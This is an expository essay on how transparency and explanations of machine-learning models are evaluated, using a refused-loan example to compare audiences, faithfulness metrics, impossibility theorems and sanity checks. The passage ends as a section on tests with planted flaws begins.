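# Measuring AI transparency for debugging, trust and accountability

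## What transparency is for and who it serves

Transparency in artificial intelligence means giving an audience information about how an AI system works, why it produced a particular output, or how its makers built and tested it. Demand for it grew with machine learning, in which a program called a model derives its rules from examples. Those rules are often so complicated that the model's developers cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI develop tools that produce explanations, which are statements, pictures or lists offered as the reason for a model's output. Some tools score how much each part of the input contributed to the output (feature attribution). Others find a small change to the input that would have altered the output (a counterfactual explanation), or retrieve similar past cases. Developers, customers, courts and regulators want transparency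 for different reasons.

### One refused loan, four questions

Suppose a bank uses a model to recommend whether to grant loans, and the bank turns down a customer. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a case like this to show that a single model calls for several kinds of explanation.

Bob wants to know the main reasons his loan was refused and something he could change, so he needs an explanation based on the features of his own application. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendations, so Arya and colleagues suggest showing her similar earlier applicants and the decisions they received. A regulator can do little with Bob's file alone and wants to see how the whole system behaves, to check that it complies with the law. The developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it.

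Each request needs a different test. The developer's explanation works if she finds a real fault and the repaired model does better on new applicants. The officer's works if she follows the sound recommendations and overrules the unsound ones. Bob's works if he gets a wrong refusal reversed, or makes a change and gets the loan next time. The regulator's works if unlawful lending is detected and lawful lending passes. Checking any of these results requires observing what happens after the explanation is given. The software toolkit that Arya and colleagues released came with eight explanation methods and two quality metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity, which a computer calculates without involving any of the four people.

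Even Bob may need two explanations, one to help him get a loan next time and another to help him challenge the decision. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) points out that advice on getting a loan next time should leave out age, since nobody can become younger. But if Bob suspects age discrimination, his age may be the feature he most needs to see. A metric that penalizes explanations for naming unchangeable features would reward the bank for leaving out his best ground for complaint.

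The bank's interests may differ from Bob's. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system into six roles and notes that their goals can conflict. For example, a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model well will game it. The six roles also cover people whom the four-way picture leaves out, such as earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model and who may care how the bank uses their data to judge strangers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings, such as debugging, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they do not. Its standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. A bank that expects Bob to use the explanation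 against it has little incentive to give him a revealing one. Evidence that a tool helps developers is therefore only weak evidence that it will help Bob, even if the software is identical.

### Weller's eight types

Adrian Weller's list of these motives in *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) is still useful. He distinguishes eight types of transparency and suggests that each may need a different kind of explanation and a different way to measure whether the explanation worked.

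1. A developer wants to understand how the system works, in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user wants a sense of what the system does and why, enough to predict it in unforeseen circumstances and to build trust in the technology.
3. Society at large wants to understand the system's strengths and limits and get over a reasonable fear of the unknown.
4. A user wants to know why the system reached one particular decision, to check that it worked properly and to challenge the decision if need be. Weller's examples are credit approval and criminal sentencing.
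5. An expert, perhaps a regulator, wants to audit a decision in detail, especially after something like a self-driving car crash, so as to assign accountability and legal liability.
6. Testers want to monitor the system and check it against safety standards.
7. A deployer (the company or body that releases the system) wants users to feel comfortable with a prediction so that they keep using the system.
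8. A deployer wants to lead users into some action, such as clicking through to buy a recommended product.

The word "user" here covers both the loan officer, who uses the bank's model, and Bob, who is only affected by its result. Tomsett and colleagues seem right to give them separate roles.

Weller's more important distinction is between an explanation's audience, who receives it, and its beneficiary, whose interests it serves. When a deployer explains something to keep a customer comfortable or to sell a product, the customer is the audience and the deployer is the beneficiary. Weller worries that an empty explanation might be enough to achieve these aims, citing a photocopier experiment in which a meaningless reason worked about as well as a real one. Even a true explanation does not fully protect the customer, because the deployer may have chosen it from many true ones for its effect.

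It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an explanation gives a user well-founded trust (type 2) or only soothes them (type 7). The user could give the same answer to "do you trust this system?" in both cases. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that become trusted without being trustworthy, and compares them to "dark patterns", which designers use to trick people into acting against their own goals.

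Weller suggests that the first six types are broadly good for society, provided that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding and hide no important details. He concedes that faithfulness is hard to define, and researchers now work with several competing definitions. If an explanation is false, a developer will look for the wrong bug, and Bob may spend a year raising his income when his application was rejected for another reason.

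Faithfulness does not guarantee the benefit, however, as one of Weller's examples shows. Six cars cross a road network, each driver taking the quickest route available, and every journey takes 83 units of time. The drivers then learn of another connecting road and reroute, and every journey now takes 92. The information was accurate, but everyone is worse off because each driver used it for private advantage. The lender's fear of gaming is similar, since applicants would also be using accurate information for their own advantage.

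Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a simpler case in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. A counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless if Bob learns from it only that a younger man would have got the loan. They also allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular answer. It seems safer to treat faithfulness as a precondition for most purposes than as the measure of success for any of them.

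Weller later expanded the workshop paper into a book chapter, *Transparency* (2017, revised 2019), which repeats the eight types and the proviso about faithfulness word for word. The chapter adds that it can be critical to know where the training data came from and who made the choices about it, and that one should look at how people will use a system in practice. It also discusses counterfactual explanations for refused loans and states that no approach to explanation is appropriate everywhere.

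### Three levels of evaluation

If each purpose needs its own test, evaluators must also decide how closely the test should match the real situation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation that differ in how much of that situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on all or part of the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors make diagnoses, doctors use them to do so and the researcher counts the errors. In the bank example, lawyers might use the model's explanations to work through cases of suspected lending discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. This evidence is the strongest, but also the slowest and most expensive to get.

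Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, so lay volunteers can replace experts. A volunteer might see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, the volunteer sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, the volunteer works out what change to the input would produce a different output.

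Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few features an explanation mentions or how shallow a decision tree is, and computes a score for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property matters, but they also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

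They wanted the levels to inform one another, and they listed matching formal scores to real applications as an open problem. One proposal was a large grid with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and a measurement in each cell of how well that method served that task. They admitted the grid would be expensive to fill, since each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

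Nine years later, the links are still mostly missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the team agreed with the model on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. They complain that researchers optimise scores without anyone verifying that the scores correlate with usefulness in an application.

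In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found only 128 papers that ran some form of human study among 18,254 containing keywords about explainability, or 0.7%. Tests with people are rare by either estimate, and the gap between 11% and 0.7% probably comes from how each team counted. Suh and colleagues started from a far wider pool and looked for studies only among the 253 papers whose wording suggested human evaluation, so they may have missed some.

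An easier option is to show people explanations and ask how useful they seem. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) says that ratings and comments from readers are the most popular way to evaluate computer-generated text, but leaves open whether they reliably estimate trust or a reader's ability to spot mistakes. He also recalls that a professor of ecology struggled with several explanations from a system that classified leaves, because they referred to features he did not normally use to tell leaves apart. An engineer who had built the system would presumably have understood them, so a good rating from one audience does not show that another would find the explanations useful.

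### Proxies and how they fail

Reader ratings and formal scores are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what people want to know. Nearly all measurement relies on proxies to some degree, and a proxy is fine as long as it changes with the thing it stands for.

Transparency is often a proxy for another goal, such as fairness or safety. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people ask for explanations when they cannot fully specify what they care about. Nobody can list every way in which a credit model might discriminate, so people ask to see its reasons and look for anything suspicious. A faithfulness score for that model is a proxy for a good explanation, which is itself a proxy for fair lending. Weller concludes that if self-driving cars pass safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to go ahead without full transparency, because the goal was safety.

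A proxy can fail because it measured something else from the start. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the feature-attribution tool LIME, compares two classifiers that sorted online postings into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out postings from the same collection, and the second scored 88.6%. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Message headers and authors' names had raised the first classifier's test score, and the researchers had removed many of these for the second. Anyone choosing by test score, as people usually do, would have picked the classifier that did worse on the new websites.

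A proxy can also start out sound but stop measuring its target once people optimise it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, encountered this problem with saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. A natural test of such a map is to remove the highlighted region and see whether the classifier's confidence drops. But a computer searching for the alteration that lowers confidence most may find a faint, almost invisible pattern that stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. The pattern would score very well on the test without showing which part of the cat had mattered. Dabkowski and Gal had to add safeguards, including a penalty on masks that are not smooth.

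Researchers can produce the same effect more slowly and unintentionally. Freiesleben and König complain that the field over-fits its explanations to human intuition by accepting methods because their pictures look right. After enough selection of this kind, a picture that looks right is weak evidence about the model.

### The wolf, the husky and the beagle

Weller gives two image examples that point to different conclusions. In the first, an explanation does what a developer would hope. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

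The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At this stage, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations marking the regions that had driven each prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background rose to 25.

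This is close to the right kind of test for debugging, because the researchers knew the true fault and could check whether people named it. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from having longer to think. The students also did not judge a sound classifier, so the test does not show whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good model as well.

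The beagle picture illustrates how to judge an explanation. It shows a photograph of a dog and the part of it that, by a separate program's estimate, led a classifier to answer "beagle". The explanation is about the classifier, which may have needed only the head, even if a person feels that a proper picture of a beagle includes legs. Weller concludes that comparing the highlighted region with what a human finds relevant does not help. The region should be highly informative to the system and no larger than necessary.

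He points to a score by Dabkowski and Gal as a promising direction. Crop the image to the smallest rectangle that holds the highlighted region, and feed the crop to the classifier. If the crop takes up a fraction *a* of the image and the classifier gives the right label a probability *p*, the score is log *a* − log *p*, and lower is better. (Any fraction below 0.05 counts as 0.05, to keep the score stable.)

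Whether the legs belong in the explanation depends on the classifier, even when the photograph is the same. In an invented example, the dog's head fills 20% of the picture, and the head and legs together fill 30%. If a classifier has 90% confidence from the head alone and 92% with the legs, the explanation scores −1.50 without the legs and −1.12 with them. Lower scores are better, so the legs make the explanation worse. If another classifier has only 30% confidence from the head but 90% with the legs, the scores are −0.41 and −1.10, so the legs should be included.

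Yet researchers and practitioners still use the human standard. Dabkowski and Gal also graded their maps by whether a box around the highlighted region overlapped sufficiently with a reference box marking the object, and reported an error rate of 36.7% for their best version. This is a reasonable test of finding objects, but as a test of explanations it would have failed an accurate map of the wolf classifier, which highlights snow, and passed a map that outlined the animal and hid the classifier's reliance on snow. Practitioners use a similar standard. In a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 44.1% checked explanations against expert knowledge, 11.8% ran user studies, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to answer, but that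 bias is unlikely to have inflated the share who did not know how to check quality.

### Outcomes and their usual stand-ins

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) proposes judging language models' explanations of their own answers by what people can do with them, though it offers no metric or experiment. The table below applies the idea to each purpose, including the deployer's purpose of keeping and persuading customers. That purpose differs from the others because clicks and renewals measure the deployer's success almost directly, though they are a poor proxy for whether the customer gained anything.

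| Purpose and audience | Outcome that would count as success | Proxy usually measured instead |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging, for a developer | She finds the true fault, and the repaired model does better on new cases | Automatic faithfulness scores; whether the highlighted features look sensible to an expert |
| Foreseeing behaviour, for a user | The user correctly predicts what the system will do in unfamiliar cases | Volunteers' predictions on simplified tasks; ratings of clarity |
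| Deciding when to rely on advice, for a loan officer | She follows right recommendations and overrules wrong ones | Stated trust; how often she agrees with the system |
| Contesting a decision, for an applicant | A wrong refusal gets reversed | Whether the bank supplied an explanation; the applicant's satisfaction with it |
| Getting a better result next time, for an applicant | The applicant takes the suggested step and then receives the loan | How small the suggested change is |
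| Audit and liability, for a regulator or court | Investigators trace the cause and identify who is responsible | Whether logs and documents exist |
| Safety monitoring, for testers and overseers | They catch dangerous behaviour in time, with few false alarms | Whether the system's stated reasoning reads plausibly; items ticked on a checklist |
| Public understanding, for society | People hold accurate beliefs about the system's strengths and limits | Number of items a company discloses; how comfortable people feel |
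| Retention and persuasion, aimed at users for the deployer's benefit | The user makes a choice they would still make if they knew all the relevant facts | Continued use, clicks and purchases |

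## Mathematical definitions of a faithful explanation

A computer can score an explanation without anyone reading it. The usual method treats the explanation as a claim about the model, changes the input, and checks whether the output changes as the claim implies. If a bank's software lists a short credit history as a reason for refusing Bob's application, a test program can delete the credit history and measure the change in the refusal score. These tests take little effort and are repeatable. But researchers have turned the idea into many formulas, and two formulas can give opposite results for the same explanation.

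*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares these formulas for feature attributions and for rationales, which name some features as the reasons without giving them numbers. Keeping only the highest-scoring features turns an attribution into a rationale. The formulas also need a number *s*(*x*) for how strongly the model supports its output on the input *x*. If the model refuses a loan, a higher *s* means that it supports refusal more strongly.

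### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions. The tester subtracts a random change *I* from the input. Multiplying each feature's attribution by the change in that feature, and adding up the results, gives the drop in *s* that the attribution predicts (written φ·*I*). The formula squares the gap between the predicted drop and the actual one, then averages over many random changes (written E):

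infidelity = E[ ( φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)] )² ]

Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every change exactly.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two scores in 2020 for models that classify text. Both apply to a rationale *R*, and *s* is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* deleted)

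A good rationale should support the output by itself, so *s* should hardly fall when the tester deletes everything else. A lower sufficiency score is therefore better, despite the name. Deleting a good rationale should also lower *s*, so a higher comprehensiveness score is better.

### A refusal with a spare reason

Suppose the bank's refusal score starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.5 if fact A, fact B or both are present, and 0.3 if fact C is present. A and B might be reports of a missed payment from two credit agencies, and C a short credit history. All three are present in Bob's file, so his score is 0.9.

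| Reason named | Score with only that fact | Score without that fact | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency, but C is better by comprehensiveness. Deleting A changes nothing because B still triggers the same penalty. The two scores still rank explanations differently when an explanation can name two reasons. Naming A and C gives a sufficiency of 0 (lower is better) and a comprehensiveness of 0.3 (higher is better), while naming A and B gives 0.3 and 0.5.

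Both scores are correct about the model. If the bank refuses anyone with a refusal score above 0.7, Bob won't get the loan by fixing A alone, but he will if he can fix C, so comprehensiveness is more useful to him. But suppose A were an unlawful ground for refusal, such as a proxy for ethnicity. Its comprehensiveness of 0 would make it look harmless, even though A adds 0.5 to the refusal score of any applicant who lacks B. A regulator would want to know about that effect, and sufficiency comes closer to showing it.

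Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester deletes one fact at a time, the score drops by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, so an attribution with those values has an infidelity of zero. But if the tester deletes all three facts at once, the score drops by 0.8, and this attribution predicts a drop of only 0.3. An attribution of 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.3 to C predicts the 0.8 drop exactly, but it wrongly predicts that deleting A or B alone would lower the score by 0.25.

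Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three scores can conflict on a single model. They construct a four-feature model and three attributions for it, each of which does best on a different score. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour. The proof does not establish how often such conflicts arise in practice.

### Choices behind every score

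Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness score into three choices:

1. Which inputs to compare with the original. The tester might delete the named features, delete everything else, or add random noise, and must also decide what to put in place of a deleted feature.
2. What counts as agreement between the explanation and the model. The output might have to fall, stay put, or change by the amount that the attribution predicts.
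3. How to combine the comparisons into one number. Most scores take an average, but some use a correlation.

They rewrite eight published scores in these terms and find three families. The first, which includes infidelity, checks whether the attribution's numbers match the changes in output. The second, which includes comprehensiveness, checks whether the output depends on the named features. The third, which includes sufficiency, checks whether the named features are enough to preserve the output.

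Shanklin and colleagues think the families differ because the general requirement is incomplete. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and one can only check the accuracy of a definite claim. "The reason was A" could mean that the model would have decided otherwise without A, or that A was enough for the decision, and the word "faithful" does not specify which. They reject the explanation that the families are imperfect measurements of the same quantity, because the scores would still differ if everyone computed them perfectly. They also don't think that researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, since all eight scores judge an explanation by the model's outputs.

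This seems right about the eight scores, but they share a standard partly because the framework only admits scores that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on pairs of inputs. This excludes the rival view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues mention that view as a possible conception of faithfulness but don't develop it.

An evaluator who reports "faithfulness 0.8" should also report the three choices and justify them by the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues try this for the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject, and find that the setting justifies some of the choices but leaves others open.

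### Equal attributions from opposite models

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a score by designing attribution methods with guaranteed mathematical properties. Two popular examples are SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input to the real one. The reference input, or collection of inputs, is called the baseline.

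Both tools are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. In the loan example, with a baseline applicant who has none of the three facts, SHAP gives 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.3 to C, which add up to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

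Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties do not help determine how the output changes when a feature changes a little. Bob needs to know this to tell whether raising his income would help, and a developer needs to know it to tell whether an X-ray model reacts to a watermark.

The theorem imagines a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income near Bob's income, or that it falls. The user's sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers when each hypothesis is true, taken over the worst model that fits it. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can do better:

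specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around Bob's value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to contain any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood, joined to straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

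A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose two models approve loans by income alone. The baseline is an income of zero, where both give an approval score of 0.2. The first model's score rises steadily to 0.5 at Bob's income and keeps rising beyond it. The second model's score rises to 0.6 at a slightly lower income, then falls to 0.5 at Bob's income and is still falling there. A complete method must give income an attribution of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both cases, even though a raise would increase Bob's score under the first model and lower it under the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can add separate functions of the other features without changing the attribution for income.

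This result concerns the worst case, and real models may be better behaved. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. First, they prove that for one simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed single features by up to 10% of their range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

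Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the given input), sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a feature, and few people care about the effect of one pixel.

The paper also has a constructive answer. If you can say exactly what you want to know, you can often find out by running the model many times. Suppose you want to know whether a model reacts to a feature at all, and that you know a limit *L* on how fast its output can change. Try *n* random values of the feature within a range δ. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model reacts by at least ε somewhere in the range, the test detects it with probability

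sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

The formula works because the output cannot change abruptly, so any reaction spans a range of inputs that a random query has a fair chance of hitting. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

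That is practical for a developer, or for a regulator with access to the model, but it doesn't help Bob, who has only the bank's letter. It also requires a reliable value of *L*, which may be hard to get for a large network.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Attributions can also change when a developer retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. These features are strongly correlated, so a model can get much the same information from either. Because training involves some randomness, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrained versions and the debt ratio first in the rest.

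Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all three of the following properties when features are correlated in this way:

- It is faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- It is stable: the same ranking applies to every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is a different property from the completeness of SHAP, which concerns sums.)

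To prove this, suppose that one version of the model attributes more to income and another attributes more to the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both versions. But a faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first for the second version, which is a contradiction.

The theorem depends entirely on the assumption that such a pair of versions exists, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. They argue that this property holds whenever features are correlated and the standard training procedure used involves randomness and treats those features alike. They acknowledge that part of this argument is informal, although the proof checker Lean has verified the four-line theorem itself. The theorem does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, or if the training procedure always produces the same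 model or is designed to favor one feature.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, which they consider a lower bound because their survey would have missed many milder cases. Their remedy is to train many models, average the SHAP values, and report a tie between features whose averages are too close to separate. On synthetic data with strongly correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced how often pairs swapped places from 18.7% to 3.7%. Some pairs in real data need more models. The worst pair in a breast cancer dataset still swapped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped only with 50.

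How much it matters to give up stability depends on whom the ranking is for. A scientist who wants to learn what predicts default should worry if the answer depends on a random seed, and averaging over models is a good remedy. But a single model refused Bob's application. If that model relied on his income, a ranking that reflects this is accurate, even if a retrained model would have relied on his debts. An average over 25 models would include 24 that played no part in his decision. The theorem also concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, so it does not directly cover the explanation of a single decision.

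### Removing features and retraining

Researchers also check the scores themselves. One concern is that deleting features may create inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it or a loan application with no income. The model's output might then change because the input is strange, whether or not the missing feature mattered.

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes attributions for every example in the dataset, deletes the highest-scoring features from each, and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model is trained on examples with features missing, if it does badly, the deleted features must have carried the information. Many popular attribution methods identified important features no better than random selection.

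In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result on three image datasets and concluded that the test was at fault. An attribution can be negative when a feature counts against the predicted class. Suppose that pointed ears are some evidence for "dog" but stronger evidence for "cat". In photographs of dogs, the ears may get a negative attribution, so they remain when the tester deletes the highest-scoring features. In photographs of cats, they get a high attribution and are deleted. Pointed ears then appear only on dogs, and the new model can use them to recognise dogs almost perfectly. The model's accuracy therefore stays high, which makes the attributions look useless even though they may have been correct.

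Cai and colleagues removed this leak by ranking features by the size of their attributions and ignoring the sign. With this ranking, accuracy in one of their illustrations fell 6% below the level for random deletion. They prefer another variant, which keeps the highest-scoring features, deletes the rest and retrains the model. It tests whether the attribution method found features that matter, whereas ROAR tests whether it found all of them. Integrated gradients ranked first on this test for all three datasets.

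They argue convincingly against ROAR, but their argument for its replacement is partly circular. They expected integrated gradients to perform best because of its theoretical properties, and they count the fact that it did as evidence that the new test works. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason to doubt that those properties guarantee much. The expectation also failed in a larger experiment, where integrated gradients did about as well as random deletion on the image model SwinT.

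Researchers still use ROAR to promote new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that deleting half the pixels according to its method's ranking reduced a retrained model's accuracy to about 30%, much lower than with rival methods. The method may be better, but the sign problem makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the test.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that retraining has another limit because it does not directly assess the explanation of a specific case. Retraining evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset, using a model other than the one that made the decision. A good result would help the bank choose which software to buy, but would not show whether Bob's own explanation was accurate.

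### Randomising the weights

Another check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned, which a neural network stores in numbers called weights. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. This erased what the model had learned, so a map that depended on it should have changed a great deal. Some maps still looked plausible, probably because they mostly traced the edges in the picture.

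Failing this check counts against a method, but passing it does little to show that the method is faithful, because a map could change completely when the weights change and still highlight the wrong regions both times.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the tester compares the two maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model that produces its own explanatory maps. After randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old ones, where 1 means the same pattern. But the most highlighted tenth of each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps had hardly changed by cosine similarity, even though the highlights had moved almost completely. The overlap seems more relevant, because people look at the highlights.

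High similarity can also come from the test itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues showing that some structure from the input survives the randomisation and keeps similarity misleadingly high. The paper therefore leaves out one popular similarity measure and reports two others. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions similar shortcomings but still runs the test on its own new method, SplitLRP. Randomising three layers of an image classifier left the method's maps almost unchanged, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. The paper deserves credit for reporting this, but readers cannot easily tell whether the result reflects a flaw in the method or in the test.

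*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem goes well beyond saliency maps. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper lists similar results for several methods for studying the inside of a neural network. In its own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier could still extract some information about whether each review was positive.

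As a remedy, the paper proposes also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting a finding only if it clearly exceeds what the copy produces. It calls this a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may pass this test, because each fits the observed behaviour equally well.

### Whether the scores agree

If several scores measure the same thing, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this for saliency maps in 2020 and found that several popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly, and that a method ranked top by one score was often ranked bottom by another. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found no consensus among language researchers on how to measure interpretability. Different measures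 had led papers to contradictory conclusions about whether attention, a component of many language models, explains the models' outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another review, reports that popular scores also give inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training.

The largest recent comparison here, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that read documents such as forms, across eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but infidelity and monotonicity did not, and the team judged both unreliable. (One of the two metrics in Arya and colleagues' toolkit was also called monotonicity.) The best explanation method overall was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes.

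There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, many faithfulness metrics hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, as occlusion does, so they somewhat favor it. Second, metrics may agree because they share a design. Shanklin and colleagues put infidelity in a different family from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so it would not be expected to track them closely. Infidelity may be unreliable, as Saifullah and colleagues say, or it may be a reasonable measure of something different. Correlations between metrics cannot show which is true, because that would require testing the metrics on models whose true reasons are known in advance.

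### No people in the formulas

Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that an explanation helped anyone. In the loan example, a rationale that names all three facts gets the best possible result on both of DeYoung and colleagues' scores, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8. For a model with hundreds of features, a rationale that names every feature would just repeat Bob's whole application. Evaluators can limit the number of reasons, but no formula measures how many reasons Bob can use, whether he understands the feature names, or whether he has time to appeal.

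Negative results apply to people more reliably than positive ones. The "user" in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a mathematical function that maps an attribution to a decision. If two opposite models produce the same attribution, no human reader, however expert, can use it to tell them apart. But when an attribution contains the answer, finding out whether people extract it requires an experiment.

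Such experiments are rare. Suh and colleagues found that only 0.7% of papers tested explanations on people, and they point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Not all of the 128 studies they found were good tests of usefulness. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

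## Tests with planted flaws, for debugging

A developer who searches a model for faults usually does not know what the fault is, or whether there is one. If an explanation tool shows her nothing alarming, she cannot tell whether the model is sound or the tool missed something. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a known fault in a model, asking people to find it, and comparing how often they succeed with and without the tool. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score the diagnosis directly and do not need a faithfulness formula.

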